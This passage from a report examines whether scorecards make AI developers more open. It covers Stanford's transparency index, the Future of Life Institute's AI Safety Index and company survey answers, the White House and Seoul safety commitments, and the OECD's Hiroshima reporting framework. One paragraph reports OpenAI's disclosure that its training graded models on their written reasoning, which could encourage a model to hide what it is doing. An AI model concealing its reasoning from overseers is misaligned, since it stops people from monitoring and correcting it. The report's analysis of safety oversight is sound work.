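The project almost certainly prompted the new disclosures of 2024, since companies made them in reports written for it or in documents they updated in response. It is harder to tell whether the grades mattered, because the companies also received a detailed list of questions, help from the researchers and a place to publish their answers. An ungraded survey with equally persistent organisers might have obtained many of the same facts, but nobody has put the same questions to similar companies without grading them.

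The 2024 scores offer a partial test of whether an earlier public score made AI developers more open. The researchers took the idea for this test from a study of face recognition systems, in which companies named in a first audit had greatly reduced their systems' racial and gender disparities a year later, while two companies new to the audit showed large ones. If an earlier score had a similar effect on AI developers, the eight that already had one should have clearly outscored the six newcomers, but they led by only about one point. The newcomers included more developers of downloadable models, who tend to score higher, and they could have learned from the 2023 results. Still, a direct request for a report, with a grade to follow, seems to have mattered more than having been graded before.

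The pressure to disclose did not last at every company. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing its computing and energy figures and still finished third. Companies may also be moving some disclosures out of public view. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) describes developers as increasingly sharing information privately, which does not raise their scores on an index that counts only public disclosure.

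In the latest edition, from December 2025, Wan and colleagues expect later scores for training data to improve because the EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of the data they use, and the index's new indicators match the EU's template for that summary. Any such improvement would be due mostly to the law, which requires the summaries regardless of the index.

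## The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, asks experts to judge how good companies' safety practices are, whereas Stanford's researchers score how much a company publishes about its models. The institute has published four editions of its AI Safety Index since December 2024 and describes one aim as "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards". It also sends each company a survey and publishes the replies, which show what companies write when they know graders will read it.

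### How seven reviewers graded nine companies

For the latest edition, published in July 2026, the Institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six domains:

- risk assessment;
- current harms;
- safety frameworks, the written rules a company sets itself for handling dangerous models;
- existential safety, mainly plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities;
- governance and accountability;
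- information sharing.

Most of the evidence for the Index came from companies' public documents, tests run by outsiders and press reports. The Institute's staff added companies' replies to a 35-question survey. Seven reviewers, mostly academics, then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best. The Institute converted the letters into numbers (4.0 for an A, 0 for an F), averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, and then averaged the six domain scores.

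Reviewers decide for themselves how much weight to give each indicator in a domain, and the Institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential. Companies and readers therefore cannot tell how much a particular answer raised or lowered a company's grade.

Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. Meta got a D+, and two Chinese companies, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, got a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. Small differences in these grades mean little. OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C because its score slipped from 2.31 to 2.28, just below the 2.3 boundary. When a domain has four reviewers and one changes a company's grade by a full letter, the company's overall score moves by about 0.04, more than OpenAI lost.

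Of the six domains, information sharing comes closest to measuring candour, but it also covers policy advocacy. The Future of Life Institute tells reviewers to reserve an A for companies that both disclose verifiable details and advocate stronger safety rules. A company that was frank about its failures but lobbied against regulation could not expect an A.

### Which companies answered the survey

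The table gives each company's overall score out of 4.3 and whether it answered the survey.

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13, links only | 2.64, no | 2.67, yes | 2.66, yes |
| OpenAI | 1.32, no | 2.10, yes | 2.31, yes | 2.28, yes |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55, links only | 1.76, no | 2.08, yes | 2.01, yes |
| Meta | 0.65, links only | 1.06, no | 1.10, no | 1.32, yes |
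| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 1.11, yes | 0.62, yes | 1.12, yes | 0.88, yes |
| xAI | 0.75, yes | 1.23, yes | 1.17, yes | 0.65, no |
| DeepSeek | – | 0.37, no | 1.02, no | 0.47, no |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | 0.98, no | 0.87, no |
| Mistral | – | – | – | 0.33, no |
| Answered | 2 of 6 | 3 of 7 | 5 of 8 | 5 of 9 |

The first survey had 85 questions. Three companies replied only with references to material they had already published, and OpenAI declined to support the project (Future of Life Institute, *FLI AI Safety Index 2024*, 2024). OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI replied to the July 2025 survey (Future of Life Institute, 2025), and Anthropic and Google joined them that winter. Meta first replied in 2026, when xAI missed a survey for the first time.

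Participation among the six original companies has grown from two to five, but none of the three companies added later has ever answered. In both of the last two editions, every company that answered scored higher than every company that did not. This fits the prediction that companies expecting low scores will be the last to take part, although the gap between the lowest scorer that answered and the highest that did not was tiny both times. The first two editions do not show this pattern. In 2024, xAI and Zhipu AI answered and finished fifth and fourth of six, and in July 2025, Anthropic came first without answering.

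### Whether answering raised grades

Between the last two editions, Meta started answering the Institute's survey and rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI stopped and fell from fourth to seventh. Meta's old score of 1.10 would have been enough for fourth place in July 2026, because xAI and Z.ai, which had been just ahead of it, both fell below that level. Meta's score did rise by 0.22, but it had also published a more detailed safety framework and carried out more tests, which reviewers would have seen without the survey. The changes in rank therefore don't by themselves show that the Institute rewarded Meta for answering or punished xAI for stopping.

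It is less clear whether xAI lost points by not answering the survey. It may have, since its grades fell most in governance and information sharing, where survey answers supply much of the evidence. But DeepSeek, which had never answered, saw its score fall by about as much over the same period, after rising by 0.65 in the previous edition. Anthropic gained 0.51 points in July 2025, when it sent no answers, and 0.03 when it first completed the survey. The Institute also changed the panel in 2026 and added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use. Because scores moved so much for reasons unrelated to participation, two companies changing places is poor evidence of how answering the survey affects a score.

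### How a company earns credit for taking part

The Institute gives companies a direct incentive to participate. In 2024 it took one grade step off the transparency mark of any company that did not engage with the survey. A step is worth about 0.3 points in one of six domains, or 0.05 in the overall score, so a company that would rather not answer the 85 questions loses little by declining.

Since 2025, engagement with the survey has instead been one of the indicators for information sharing, and reviewers decide how much it counts. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute named OpenAI's comprehensive answers among the company's strengths. That December, it listed completing the survey as progress by Anthropic and Google, and advised Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud to complete it. The institute also grades companies that never reply, as some hospital graders do.

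Another of the ten indicators for information sharing in 2026 is whether a company filed a report under the Hiroshima framework. The Future of Life Institute credits Anthropic, OpenAI and Google with a "substantive submission" and records none from the other six, noting that the three Chinese companies are not based in a G7 country. Because the indicator concerns whether a company filed, admitting a weakness in the report earns no extra credit. The OECD publishes the reports without scores, but the index's use of them means that they are no longer entirely ungraded for these companies, which makes them harder to compare with the survey.

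### Blunt answers in the first survey

xAI's replies in 2024 are probably the frankest that any large AI developer has given to a scorecard. It reported having no full-time cybersecurity experts that February and carrying out no comprehensive risk assessments before training. Asked about a safety team, it wrote "Not yet but interviews starting". On whether an internal body reviewed decisions to release models, the answer was "Not E's style". The employee who answered for internal audit, signing as Dan, described looking around and going to "various random meetings".

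Zhipu AI completed the same survey and answered "Not convenient to disclose" eight times, including to questions about its board's powers and how it tests models during training. Zhipu AI and xAI both got a C for transparency and communication, the highest grade in that domain, so reviewers gave xAI no visible advantage for being more frank. xAI also got an F in four of the other five domains. Its weak practices would probably have earned low grades anyway, but the result would have given other companies little encouragement to be as frank.

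The Institute has since replaced the survey with a shorter, mostly multiple-choice one. This makes answers easier to compare but leaves less room for remarks like xAI's.

### What companies admitted in 2026

#### Whistleblowing

OpenAI linked to its published policy on how staff can raise concerns, and its answers also revealed limits. It did not tick former employees on a list of people whom a policy might protect against retaliation. It also did not tick misleading statements to outsiders about what its AI can do on a list of concerns that staff might report. Anthropic and Meta ticked everything on both lists.

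Anthropic linked to a policy for reporting breaches of its safety framework and mentioned a broader whistleblowing policy that remains internal. Meta said its policy was not public. When asked why on the form, Meta wrote only that its staff could read the policy and that its code of conduct contained a summary.

On paper, OpenAI's protections look narrower than Meta's. The reviewers still gave OpenAI a C for governance and Meta a D+, partly because Meta was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that stops someone from criticising the company. They also found that OpenAI's and Google's records on whistleblowing did not match their policies. In these cases, the reviewers could compare the companies' own accounts with press reports and complaints.

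#### Outside testing

The survey asked each company whether independent organisations with no financial or governance ties to it had tested its current model before release. Z.ai said no, and the other four said yes.

The next question, which the Institute had revised for this edition, asked about those ties in detail. OpenAI listed only three organisations as having no financial ties to it: the American and British government institutes for AI testing, and METR, a nonprofit evaluator. OpenAI had already said that METR did not directly evaluate GPT-5.5, the model in question, so the two government institutes are the only testers of that model that OpenAI described as financially independent. Google said that it pays its testers but that payment does not depend on their conclusions. Anthropic and Meta left the question blank.

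OpenAI and Google also acknowledged that they have the final say over what their model documents report about outside tests. A more precise question thus revealed qualifications that a simple "yes" had hidden, and an ungraded survey could have used the same wording.

#### Internal deployment

OpenAI admitted that many of its staff had begun using its model before outsiders finished testing it. This lapse is similar to the one in the invented example, where a company's engineers used a model too early. The Institute described OpenAI as the only company to disclose whether external testing or internal use came first, although the Institute's published table includes another company's reply that testing came first. The Institute listed OpenAI's late testing among the industry's weaknesses because it left the period of internal use largely unassessed.

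OpenAI was less direct. When asked what safety testing it requires before broad internal use, it chose "Other" and described how it monitors AI agents that write code for its staff, but did not state a requirement. It referred back to that answer in the next question, which asked about safeguards. Each of the three questions on internal deployment was answered by only two of the five companies.

#### Blanks, links and missing details

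The last part of the survey has eight main questions on safety practices, so the five companies could have given 40 answers. Eleven are blank, which the Institute allows, and three consist only of links. Two more give general prose instead of choosing from the options offered. In one of these, OpenAI was asked whether it had run an emergency drill in the past year, among other measures. It described its ability to withdraw a faulty model but did not mention a drill.

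Even completed answers can omit important information. Anthropic and Meta both said that their safety frameworks were "substantially implemented". That option asked them to name whatever was still missing, but neither did. Google said that its framework was fully implemented, but the Institute told reviewers that implementation was in progress.

Google also chose an option stating that it had modified its model after the final safety tests and had described all such changes in the model's documentation. It explained that the changes were "very minor" and that the summary published with Gemini 3.1 Pro had not mentioned them. The explanation contradicts the option, but Google was more candid than if it had chosen the option without explaining.

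OpenAI came closest to volunteering a failure when it mentioned that its training had accidentally graded some released models on their written reasoning, which could encourage a model to hide what it is doing. It said it had fixed the fault and found no clear sign of damage. OpenAI had already published an account of the mistake, so repeating it carried little extra risk. Companies made most of the other admissions by selecting answers from a list, which suggests that they will acknowledge a gap when the question names it but seldom raise one unprompted.

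### What reviewers did with a frank answer

The Institute asked companies whether they have a written policy requiring them to notify outside authorities when tests show that a model exceeds the company's own limit for unacceptable risk. OpenAI selected "No policy". The Institute copied this answer into the incident reporting evidence for reviewers, and later recommended that OpenAI commit to notifying authorities.

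Google replied that it would "aim to share relevant information with appropriate government authorities" in some circumstances. The Institute presented this to reviewers as a commitment, although the wording leaves Google free to decide when sharing is appropriate. This made Google's vague intention look better than OpenAI's clear admission. Both companies got a B- for information sharing, so OpenAI's answer may not have hurt it overall, but nobody can tell without the reviewers' individual grades.

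A confident answer can also help a company's assessment. Z.ai ticked all five emergency measures listed in the survey, including a 24-hour communication protocol and points of contact with government agencies. The Institute then named "meaningful incident-response infrastructure" among the company's strengths. Z.ai's claim may well be true, but reviewers cannot check it from the survey.

The Future of Life Institute cannot independently verify companies' claims and must assume that official reports are truthful, which it calls a significant limitation. It also finds it hard to tell whether a company has poor safety practices or just discloses little about them. It leaves out some important matters, such as how much companies invest in protecting their models from theft, because companies rarely disclose them. The domain of current harms depends less on self-reports because it uses outside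 tests and records of incidents, though the Institute warns that these probably understate the harm.

### Objections from companies and critics

Mistral, which came last, argued in a statement quoted in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that the index penalises companies that let anyone download their models. It said that customers can add the safety controls they need, and that outside scrutiny of open models is a check on companies that decide in private what is safe.

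The objection has some force for the indicator of whether users can retrain a model to remove its safeguards, because a company has little control over a model once people have downloaded it. But it doesn't explain Mistral's F for governance or its failure to publish the safety framework it promised in Seoul, since neither depends on whether a model is open.

A broader objection is that the Institute grades companies while campaigning to change them. Axios points out that the Institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risks, and that several prominent reviewers share its concerns. In December 2025 the Institute added an indicator for endorsing its own statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. A company could disagree with that statement and still be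 honest about its safety practices.

The Institute defends the index by saying that it chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, gives them absolute standards, and publishes the evidence they see. It concedes that their backgrounds inevitably shape their judgments. Signing the statement seems to have little effect on the grades. Z.ai's chief executive signed it and the company got a D for information sharing, whereas nobody in Anthropic's leadership signed and Anthropic got the highest grade, a B+. But the Institute also chose the indicators, and a panel with different views about AI might well rank the companies differently.

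### Whether grades changed what companies do

Max Tegmark, who leads the Institute, told Axios that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at companies. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reports that he also cited Google's greater openness about its whistleblowing policy as an improvement. Tegmark has an interest in the index's success, but the whistleblowing indicator allows a rough test of his claim.

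In July 2025, OpenAI was the only company that had published its full whistleblowing policy. The Future of Life Institute advised Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta to do the same, as a way to improve their scores with modest effort. A year later, only Anthropic of those four had published its policy, while Google and Meta had disclosed some details. This is a modest response to a specific request that was easy to meet. The grades were also not the only pressure on companies, since OpenAI had published its policy only after journalists revealed restrictive non-disparagement terms.

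Safety frameworks also became more complete in 2026, but the Institute notes that legal deadlines in the United States and Europe were approaching. Reviewers found that over the same period, despite the public grades, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had weakened or dropped commitments to pause development if their models became too dangerous.

The influence of other scorers is no easier to isolate. SaferAI, a nonprofit, rates companies' published safety frameworks, and AI Lab Watch, a website run by Zach Stein-Perlman, has assessed what leading developers do to avert catastrophic risks. The Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence on frameworks, and AI Lab Watch's record of safety research. A company that improves its framework may therefore raise its standing with more than one scorer, and no one could tell from the improvement alone which scorer, if any, prompted it.

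## Promises made to the White House and at the Seoul summit

Between July 2023 and July 2024, sixteen companies made eight promises about AI safety to the White House. In May 2024, nine of them and seven other companies made another set of promises at a summit in Seoul. Neither agreement made anyone responsible for checking whether the companies kept their promises. Researchers later used public evidence to grade how well companies had kept the White House promises, while a magazine and a policy institute asked the companies what they had done. The grades can therefore be compared with the companies' own accounts.

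### What the companies promised the White House

Seven companies signed the White House commitments in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024. The promises filled three pages and were meant to last until regulations on the same issues came into force. They covered only future models more powerful than any on the market, in the July 2023 version, or more powerful than the company's own best model, in the September version.

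The table lists the promises with the average scores that Wang and colleagues gave the sixteen companies in the first version of their study.

| Promise | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Test models for dangers, using both staff and outsiders | 3 | 35% |
| Share information about risks with companies and governments | 4 | 50% |
| Protect unreleased models from theft | 3 | 17% |
| Encourage outsiders to find and report flaws | 2 | 34% |
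| Help people recognise AI-generated sound and images | 4 | 92% |
| Publish models' abilities, limits and suitable uses | 7 | 64% |
| Do research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Use AI to help with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |

Only the sixth promise required companies to publish anything, and it concerned their models rather than their progress on the other seven promises. The White House set up no way to monitor that progress. Wang and colleagues call this a design flaw and suggest that companies making such promises should report after six months on what they did about each one.

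### How researchers graded the promises

The researchers divided the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They used only evidence the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, not leaks or press reports. Two of them independently scored every company on every indicator and agreed on 76% of the 480 decisions, a lower rate than for Stanford's index. The researchers attribute many of the disagreements to the promises' vague wording.

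OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. The average was 53% in the results section of the published conference version, while the abstracts of different versions give 52% to 54%. This average is inflated because companies that make no audio or images automatically earned points for labelling them. Without the four indicators on AI-generated content, the average falls to about 47%.

The scores fit the prediction that companies say more when they have agreed to publish. In the first version, companies earned 64% of the points for public reporting and 39% for the other promises (excluding AI-generated content). Part of the difference is commercial, since every company described what its models could do, which helps sell them. Companies still missed more than a third of the public reporting points, even though staying silent breaks that promise. Some of those misses may be excusable,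 because the researchers scored each company's flagship model whether or not it was powerful enough for the promise to apply.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. The seven companies that signed first also outscored the later signers, but six of them were Forum members and the seventh, Inflection, scored only 37%, so signing early explains little by itself. Forum members generally earned a point for belonging to a body that shares information about risks, but one point out of 30 cannot explain the gap between members and non-members.

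A company often earns a point for doing something, however well it does it. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with child-protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. OpenAI got full marks for encouraging outsiders to report flaws. But a year after the first promises, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that OpenAI's bug bounty, which pays people for finding flaws, excluded problems with its models. OpenAI also got full marks for testing, although Transformer cites a *Washington Post* report that the company rushed through its internal tests of GPT-4o in a week.

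### Why eleven companies scored zero on security

A model's weights are the numbers it learns during training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The study's three indicators for this promise are whether a company has security practices for its weights, a programme to detect threats from its own staff, and limits on who can access the weights.

Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each met two of the indicators, and Amazon and Google each met one. The other eleven companies met none, so the sixteen together earned eight of 48 points, or 17%. Only Anthropic disclosed that it had an insider-threat programme. OpenAI and Microsoft described secure research environments and access controls.

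Two companies that publish nothing about their security would both score zero out of three, even if one encrypts its weights, lets only ten engineers use them and watches for unusual copying, while the other leaves them on a shared drive. A third company could score three by describing all the right measures without ever carrying them out.

A company could also score zero because it had little to protect. Palantir, which sells data-analysis software, mostly uses other companies' models. Meta lets anyone download the weights of its flagship model, although it still had unreleased models to guard. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the promise made little sense for some companies that signed it.

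The researchers also accept that complete openness about security could weaken it. They defend the scoring by arguing that the promises were public and prominent, and that the companies say they support transparency. Because the study counts only what companies publish, each company controls its own score. At least one company met each security indicator, so the researchers argue that the others could probably disclose more without making their models less secure.

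This last argument is persuasive for basic facts, such as whether a company has an insider-threat programme, which would hardly help a thief, but weaker for how the programme works. Later disclosures support the researchers' view, as most developers in Stanford's 2025 index described how they protect their models from theft. The indicators therefore probably put little pressure on companies to reveal dangerous secrets. But the scores don't show which company's models would be hardest to steal.

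### What companies said when asked

In 2024, a year after the first promises, Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and all but Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues, the replies gave evidence of progress on testing, watermarking (hidden marks that identify AI-generated content) and safety research, but less on sharing information, encouraging outside reports of flaws and public reporting. The later scores largely agree, except on public reporting, where the same seven companies earned 37 of 49 possible points. The researchers searched hundreds of documents, whereas the magazine relied on brief replies, which can omit both what a company has done and what it has not.

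The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, emailed companies in December 2024 to ask about their White House promises and a separate set of promises on elections. It published the replies it received from Amazon (2025) and others, including seven of the sixteen White House signatories. Microsoft's reply covered only the election promises. The table shows some of the answers alongside scores from the first version of the study.

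| Company and promise | What the company told the Brennan Center | Score for that promise |
|---|---|---|
| Inflection, protecting weights | It encrypts them, restricts access and does extra background checks on staff who handle them | 0% |
| Inflection, labelling AI content | It does not yet have a formal watermarking system | 100% |
| OpenAI, public reporting | Its reports on new models discuss limitations that affect appropriate use | 71%, with no points for limitations or appropriate uses |
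| Palantir, outside reports of flaws | Its bug bounty dates from 2019 and covers all its infrastructure and software | 0% |

Inflection, which makes chatbots, sent its answers in January 2025, after the study's cut-off date. Its description of how it protects its model weights may be true, but nobody outside the company could check it. Still, the answer shows that a company can describe its security in two sentences without revealing much, as Wang and colleagues argue.

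Inflection received a perfect score on watermarking because it did not make audio or images. Its own answer was more informative than the score. It was also fairly open about two other gaps, saying that it was "exploring ways to involve" independent experts in testing its models and that it planned to publish regular reports on the models' abilities and limits. Eighteen months earlier, it had promised to do both.

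OpenAI's reply was much longer and had many links, but it admitted almost no gaps. Its description of its model reports closely follows the wording of the promise, yet the researchers did not find enough in those reports to award the points for limitations and appropriate uses. Under the promise to help citizens understand AI, OpenAI listed stories about customers using its products, including a jobs website and a drug company. None of the sixteen companies in the study earned the point for this promise.

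Palantir may have received its zero because Wang and colleagues read the promise strictly. They gave Salesforce, a business software company, no credit for its bug bounty because the company had not specified that the scheme covered its AI systems, and Palantir's statement doesn't mention AI systems either. Meta claimed to have kept its promise to share information by publishing material about its models, but the researchers gave credit only for sharing beyond what a company tells the public.

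Amazon wrote about testing, industry partnerships and labelling AI content. Its security passage mostly covered protecting customers' data and did not mention Amazon's own model weights or threats from staff. This looks like the selective reporting that economists would predict, but an omission from a short statement is weak evidence of a broken promise, since Amazon also left out its public reports on its models, for which it scored 86%.

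Stability AI, which makes image generators, asked for a five-minute call before sending its statement, to give some "off record context". Anything more it disclosed by phone would not have reached the public. Its written statement gives specific dates, including June 2024 for the start of its internal testing programme, nine months after it promised to test its models.

Anthropic was not among the companies whose replies the Center published, but it already had a web page listing each of its commitments alongside the actions meant to fulfil it. Wang and colleagues recommend this format to other companies, though they note that the page does not prove that Anthropic met their standard.

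### How the response depended on who asked

In February 2024, 27 AI and social media companies signed an accord in Munich promising to limit the use of deceptive AI content in elections. One of its eight promises was to be transparent with the public. The companies then had three opportunities to report on their progress: a May letter from Mark Warner, who chaired the US Senate's intelligence committee; a September update on the accord's website; and the Brennan Center's December email.

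The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) found that 85% of companies gave Senator Warner some information, fewer than half posted an update on the website, and only 12 of the 27 answered the Center. The companies that replied to Warner addressed 75% of the promises on average, compared with 66% across all three opportunities.

Google's answers also differed in detail. On the accord's website, it said it supported efforts to improve media literacy. It told Warner that it had put €25 million into media literacy and displayed election information on several of its services. The Center rated the promise to educate the public as only partly met based on the first answer, but as met based on the second.

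Warner, who did not grade the companies, got more replies than the Center, which told them it would evaluate their answers. This is probably because companies have more reason to please a powerful senator than a policy institute. Timing may also have mattered, since by December the American election was over and many companies had already answered Warner. The Center cited his letter and their replies in its emails.

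The Brennan Center's ratings have the same weakness as the White House scores. The Center accepted companies' claims without verifying them, and it gave its lowest rating both to promises that a company had not kept and to promises on which the company gave no information. About two-thirds of these lowest ratings went to companies that had sent no report, according to the Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025). The rest went to companies that had sent a report but skipped that promise.

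### What the companies promised in Seoul

The Seoul promises focused on severe risks from the most advanced models. Companies agreed to assess these risks, set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and explain how they would stay below them. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not reduce its risks enough, as Total Telecom's *UK puts AI safety in the spotlight at the AI Seoul Summit* reported. The remaining promises covered investing in safety, internal accountability, public transparency and involving outsiders. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists the companies that signed, including several that joined later.

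The Seoul promises required more reporting than those made to the White House. Each company was to publish a safety framework, and Tech Monitor reported that the companies were to define their thresholds before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Companies could withhold details if publishing them would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit, but they were still expected to share those details with trusted bodies such as their home governments. The companies decided which details qualified.

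An earlier promise was easier to check. At the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, four developers agreed to let outsiders test their models before release. The British government's AI Safety Institute could tell whether they had kept this promise because it was supposed to receive the access. *Politico* reported in April 2024 that three of the four had not yet provided it, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. A British government spokesperson told Computer Weekly that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" when asked whether voluntary promises were enough.

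### Grading the Seoul frameworks or quoting them

It is easy to check whether a company has published a framework, but harder to judge the framework's quality. SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute grade the frameworks. The nonprofit evaluator METR instead compiles an unranked inventory, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which quotes companies' published policies under shared headings such as dangerous capabilities, the security of model weights and the conditions for halting development.

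The Institute can penalise a company that has not published a framework, as it did with Mistral, whereas METR's inventory has nothing to quote from such a company. But the inventory shows the exact wording of each policy, which a letter grade doesn't show. For example, two companies might both say they would halt development, but one might do so whenever a model crossed a threshold and the other only if its competitors stopped too.

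Wording matters because companies write their own frameworks and can revise them. To keep their Seoul promise not to develop models whose risks they could not control, four leading companies had committed to pause development, but by July 2026 they had weakened or dropped those commitments. A tracker that records only whether a company has a framework would show no change, since all four still have one. A grade might fall, or it might stay the same if the company had improved other parts of its framework. To find out exactly what a company no longer promises, readers have to compare the old and new texts.

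## The Hiroshima reporting framework: public reports without scores

Organisations in the Hiroshima AI Process answer a common set of questions, whereas METR's inventory quotes policies that companies wrote for other purposes. The OECD, an intergovernmental body that advises its members on policy, publishes the answers in full and without scores. If companies conceal weaknesses mainly because they fear a low grade, they should be franker in these reports than on a scorecard. The 2025 reports from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic give little sign of this.

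### From a G7 summit to 39 questions

The G7, a group of seven large democracies, launched the process at its Hiroshima summit in May 2023. By the end of that year, its members had agreed on a voluntary code of conduct listing eleven actions for organisations that develop advanced AI. They then asked the OECD to find ways to monitor how organisations applied the code, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The OECD tested a questionnaire in the summer of 2024 and opened it to all eligible organisations in February 2025.

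The questionnaire, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has 39 questions in seven parts:

- identifying and evaluating risks (8 questions);
- managing risks and keeping information secure (8);
- publishing information about advanced AI systems (5);
- governance and handling of incidents (8);
- labelling AI-generated content (2);
- safety research (4);
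- benefits to society (4).

All but one of the questions are open-ended, and organisations can write as much or as little as they like. The questions are about what an organisation does, and none covers a particular incident, a skipped test or a policy not yet carried out. The closest is a request for caveats about how the organisation measures risk.

Participation is voluntary. Under the rules in force during the pilot of the second version, participants must answer every question, attest that their answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge, and report again within twelve months. The OECD may ask for supporting information that it will not publish. It may also remove an organisation from its list of participants for giving inaccurate information or acting contrary to its report. But OECD staff do not check the substance of the answers, so a false answer is likely to have consequences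 only if an outsider exposes it.

### What version 2.0 changed

The OECD launched version 2.0 of the framework on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. It wanted to make reporting easier, especially for small and medium-sized companies, and to cover newer technology such as AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human direction (OECD, 2026). Each organisation now starts by stating whether it develops models, builds applications on them or uses them, and the form marks the questions most relevant to each role.

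The biggest change is that many open questions are now checklists with space for an explanation. In the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, the checklist of ways to find risks includes internal and external red teaming, in which testers attack a system to expose its weaknesses. Another question covers who has the authority to deploy a model and what evidence they need. In 2025, a company could describe its testing at length without mentioning who made the final decision.

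Lists may reveal more gaps, as they did in the Future of Life Institute's survey. But an unticked box in version 2.0 does not necessarily mean that an organisation lacks that measure. When asked how it secures its tests, the organisation may ignore the list and describe its approach in general terms under "other".

Some of the options also do not describe safeguards. In the list of measures for using training data lawfully, a company can tick that its training is "a non-consumptive use of any underlying data". This sounds more like a defense against a copyright claim than a precaution.

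### Who has reported

Twenty-five organisations reported in the first round, and by 30 November the OECD had listed 35 reports for 2026. Sixteen came from organisations that had also reported in 2025, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Ten of the 19 newcomers were from France, which held the G7 presidency and hosted the launch.

The other nine organisations from the first round, including Amazon, SoftBank and AI21 Labs, had no 2026 report on the list, although more than a year had passed since their last one. More than 50 organisations had pledged to use version 2.0 by its launch. Six months later, only about 20 of them had a 2026 report on the list, and Amazon and Mistral were among those without one. Some may still report, since the OECD accepts submissions at any time. The list of reports doesn't show which organisations are missing, so readers have to compare it with the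 list of pledges to find out.

Some companies have not reported under the framework even though it gives no scores. Meta helped shape the questionnaire but has never filed a report with the OECD. It did write one for Stanford's index in 2025 and answered the Future of Life Institute's survey in 2026. IBM, which got the highest score in the history of Stanford's index, has not filed with the OECD either. In 2025, Anthropic and Microsoft reported to the OECD but did not write a report for Stanford.

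One explanation comes from *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study by the think tank Brookings Institution and the digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology. (HAIP stands for Hiroshima AI Process.) The study suggests that companies hoping to improve their reputation may have less reason to take part, because readers cannot easily tell which companies have stronger practices. The framework does not rank companies, whereas a company like IBM can come first in Stanford's index.

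They also found that fewer than half of the 17 organisations in the task force that helped to develop the framework had submitted a report. Some of the 17 had little to report as AI developers, including SaferAI, which rates other companies' safety frameworks, and LNE, a French testing laboratory. The lack of reports from Meta and Mistral is stronger evidence of a poor response from the organisations that knew the framework best, because both develop AI models.

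### Why companies objected to scores

In April and May 2025, three Japanese researchers interviewed staff from 11 of the first 19 organisations to report. Seven of the 11 were Japanese companies, and the other four were Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce. Most of the interviewees had drafted their company's answers. All spoke anonymously and in a personal capacity, for 30 to 45 minutes per company. Some companies shared a session because of scheduling problems, which may have made their staff more guarded.

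*Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025) found that companies were writing for different readers. Some wanted to show governments that they were ready for regulation, or to influence that regulation. Others were writing for business customers, the public or their own staff. Many found the questions hard to interpret and did not know how much detail to give, or whether to describe a particular model or the whole company.

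The companies also worried about how others might use their answers. In slides for an OECD workshop in June 2025, Ema and colleagues listed the risk of scoring or ranking as one concern and noted a preference to keep the framework "voluntary and non-evaluative". The companies' main argument was that their business models differ, and many said that nobody should use the reports for ranking or scoring without taking this into account, according to *Transparency and Integrity in HAIP Reporting Framework* (2025), a later presentation by the same researchers.

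This is a reasonable objection to a single ranking of every participant. The first round included OpenAI, several telephone companies and a Korean preparatory school. TELUS Digital, a Canadian service provider, marked several sections as not applicable because it does not deploy advanced AI systems. A score that treated those answers as failures would be misleading. But the objection is much weaker if the comparison covers only the few companies that train the most capable models, because their businesses are far more alike. Bogen and colleagues mention another possible motive, that closer comparison might expose a company's gaps.

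In June 2025, Ema and colleagues held a meeting in Tokyo for the interviewees, officials and academics. They presented criteria for evaluating the reports and a sample ranking, to which some participants objected strongly. In their article for the OECD's website, they call it a "draft scoring system", but they do not explain whether they favoured scoring at the time or wanted to see how companies would react. Bogen and colleagues also write of the Tokyo study that participants objected to a ranking or scoring system "proposed by the authors", which is only partly right.

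In their working paper, however, Ema and colleagues do not recommend scoring. They warn auditors, rating agencies and journalists that simple scores could lead companies to focus on improving their scores at the expense of transparency. They cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less useful once people make it a target. They want readers to treat a report as a public good and give companies credit for submitting one.

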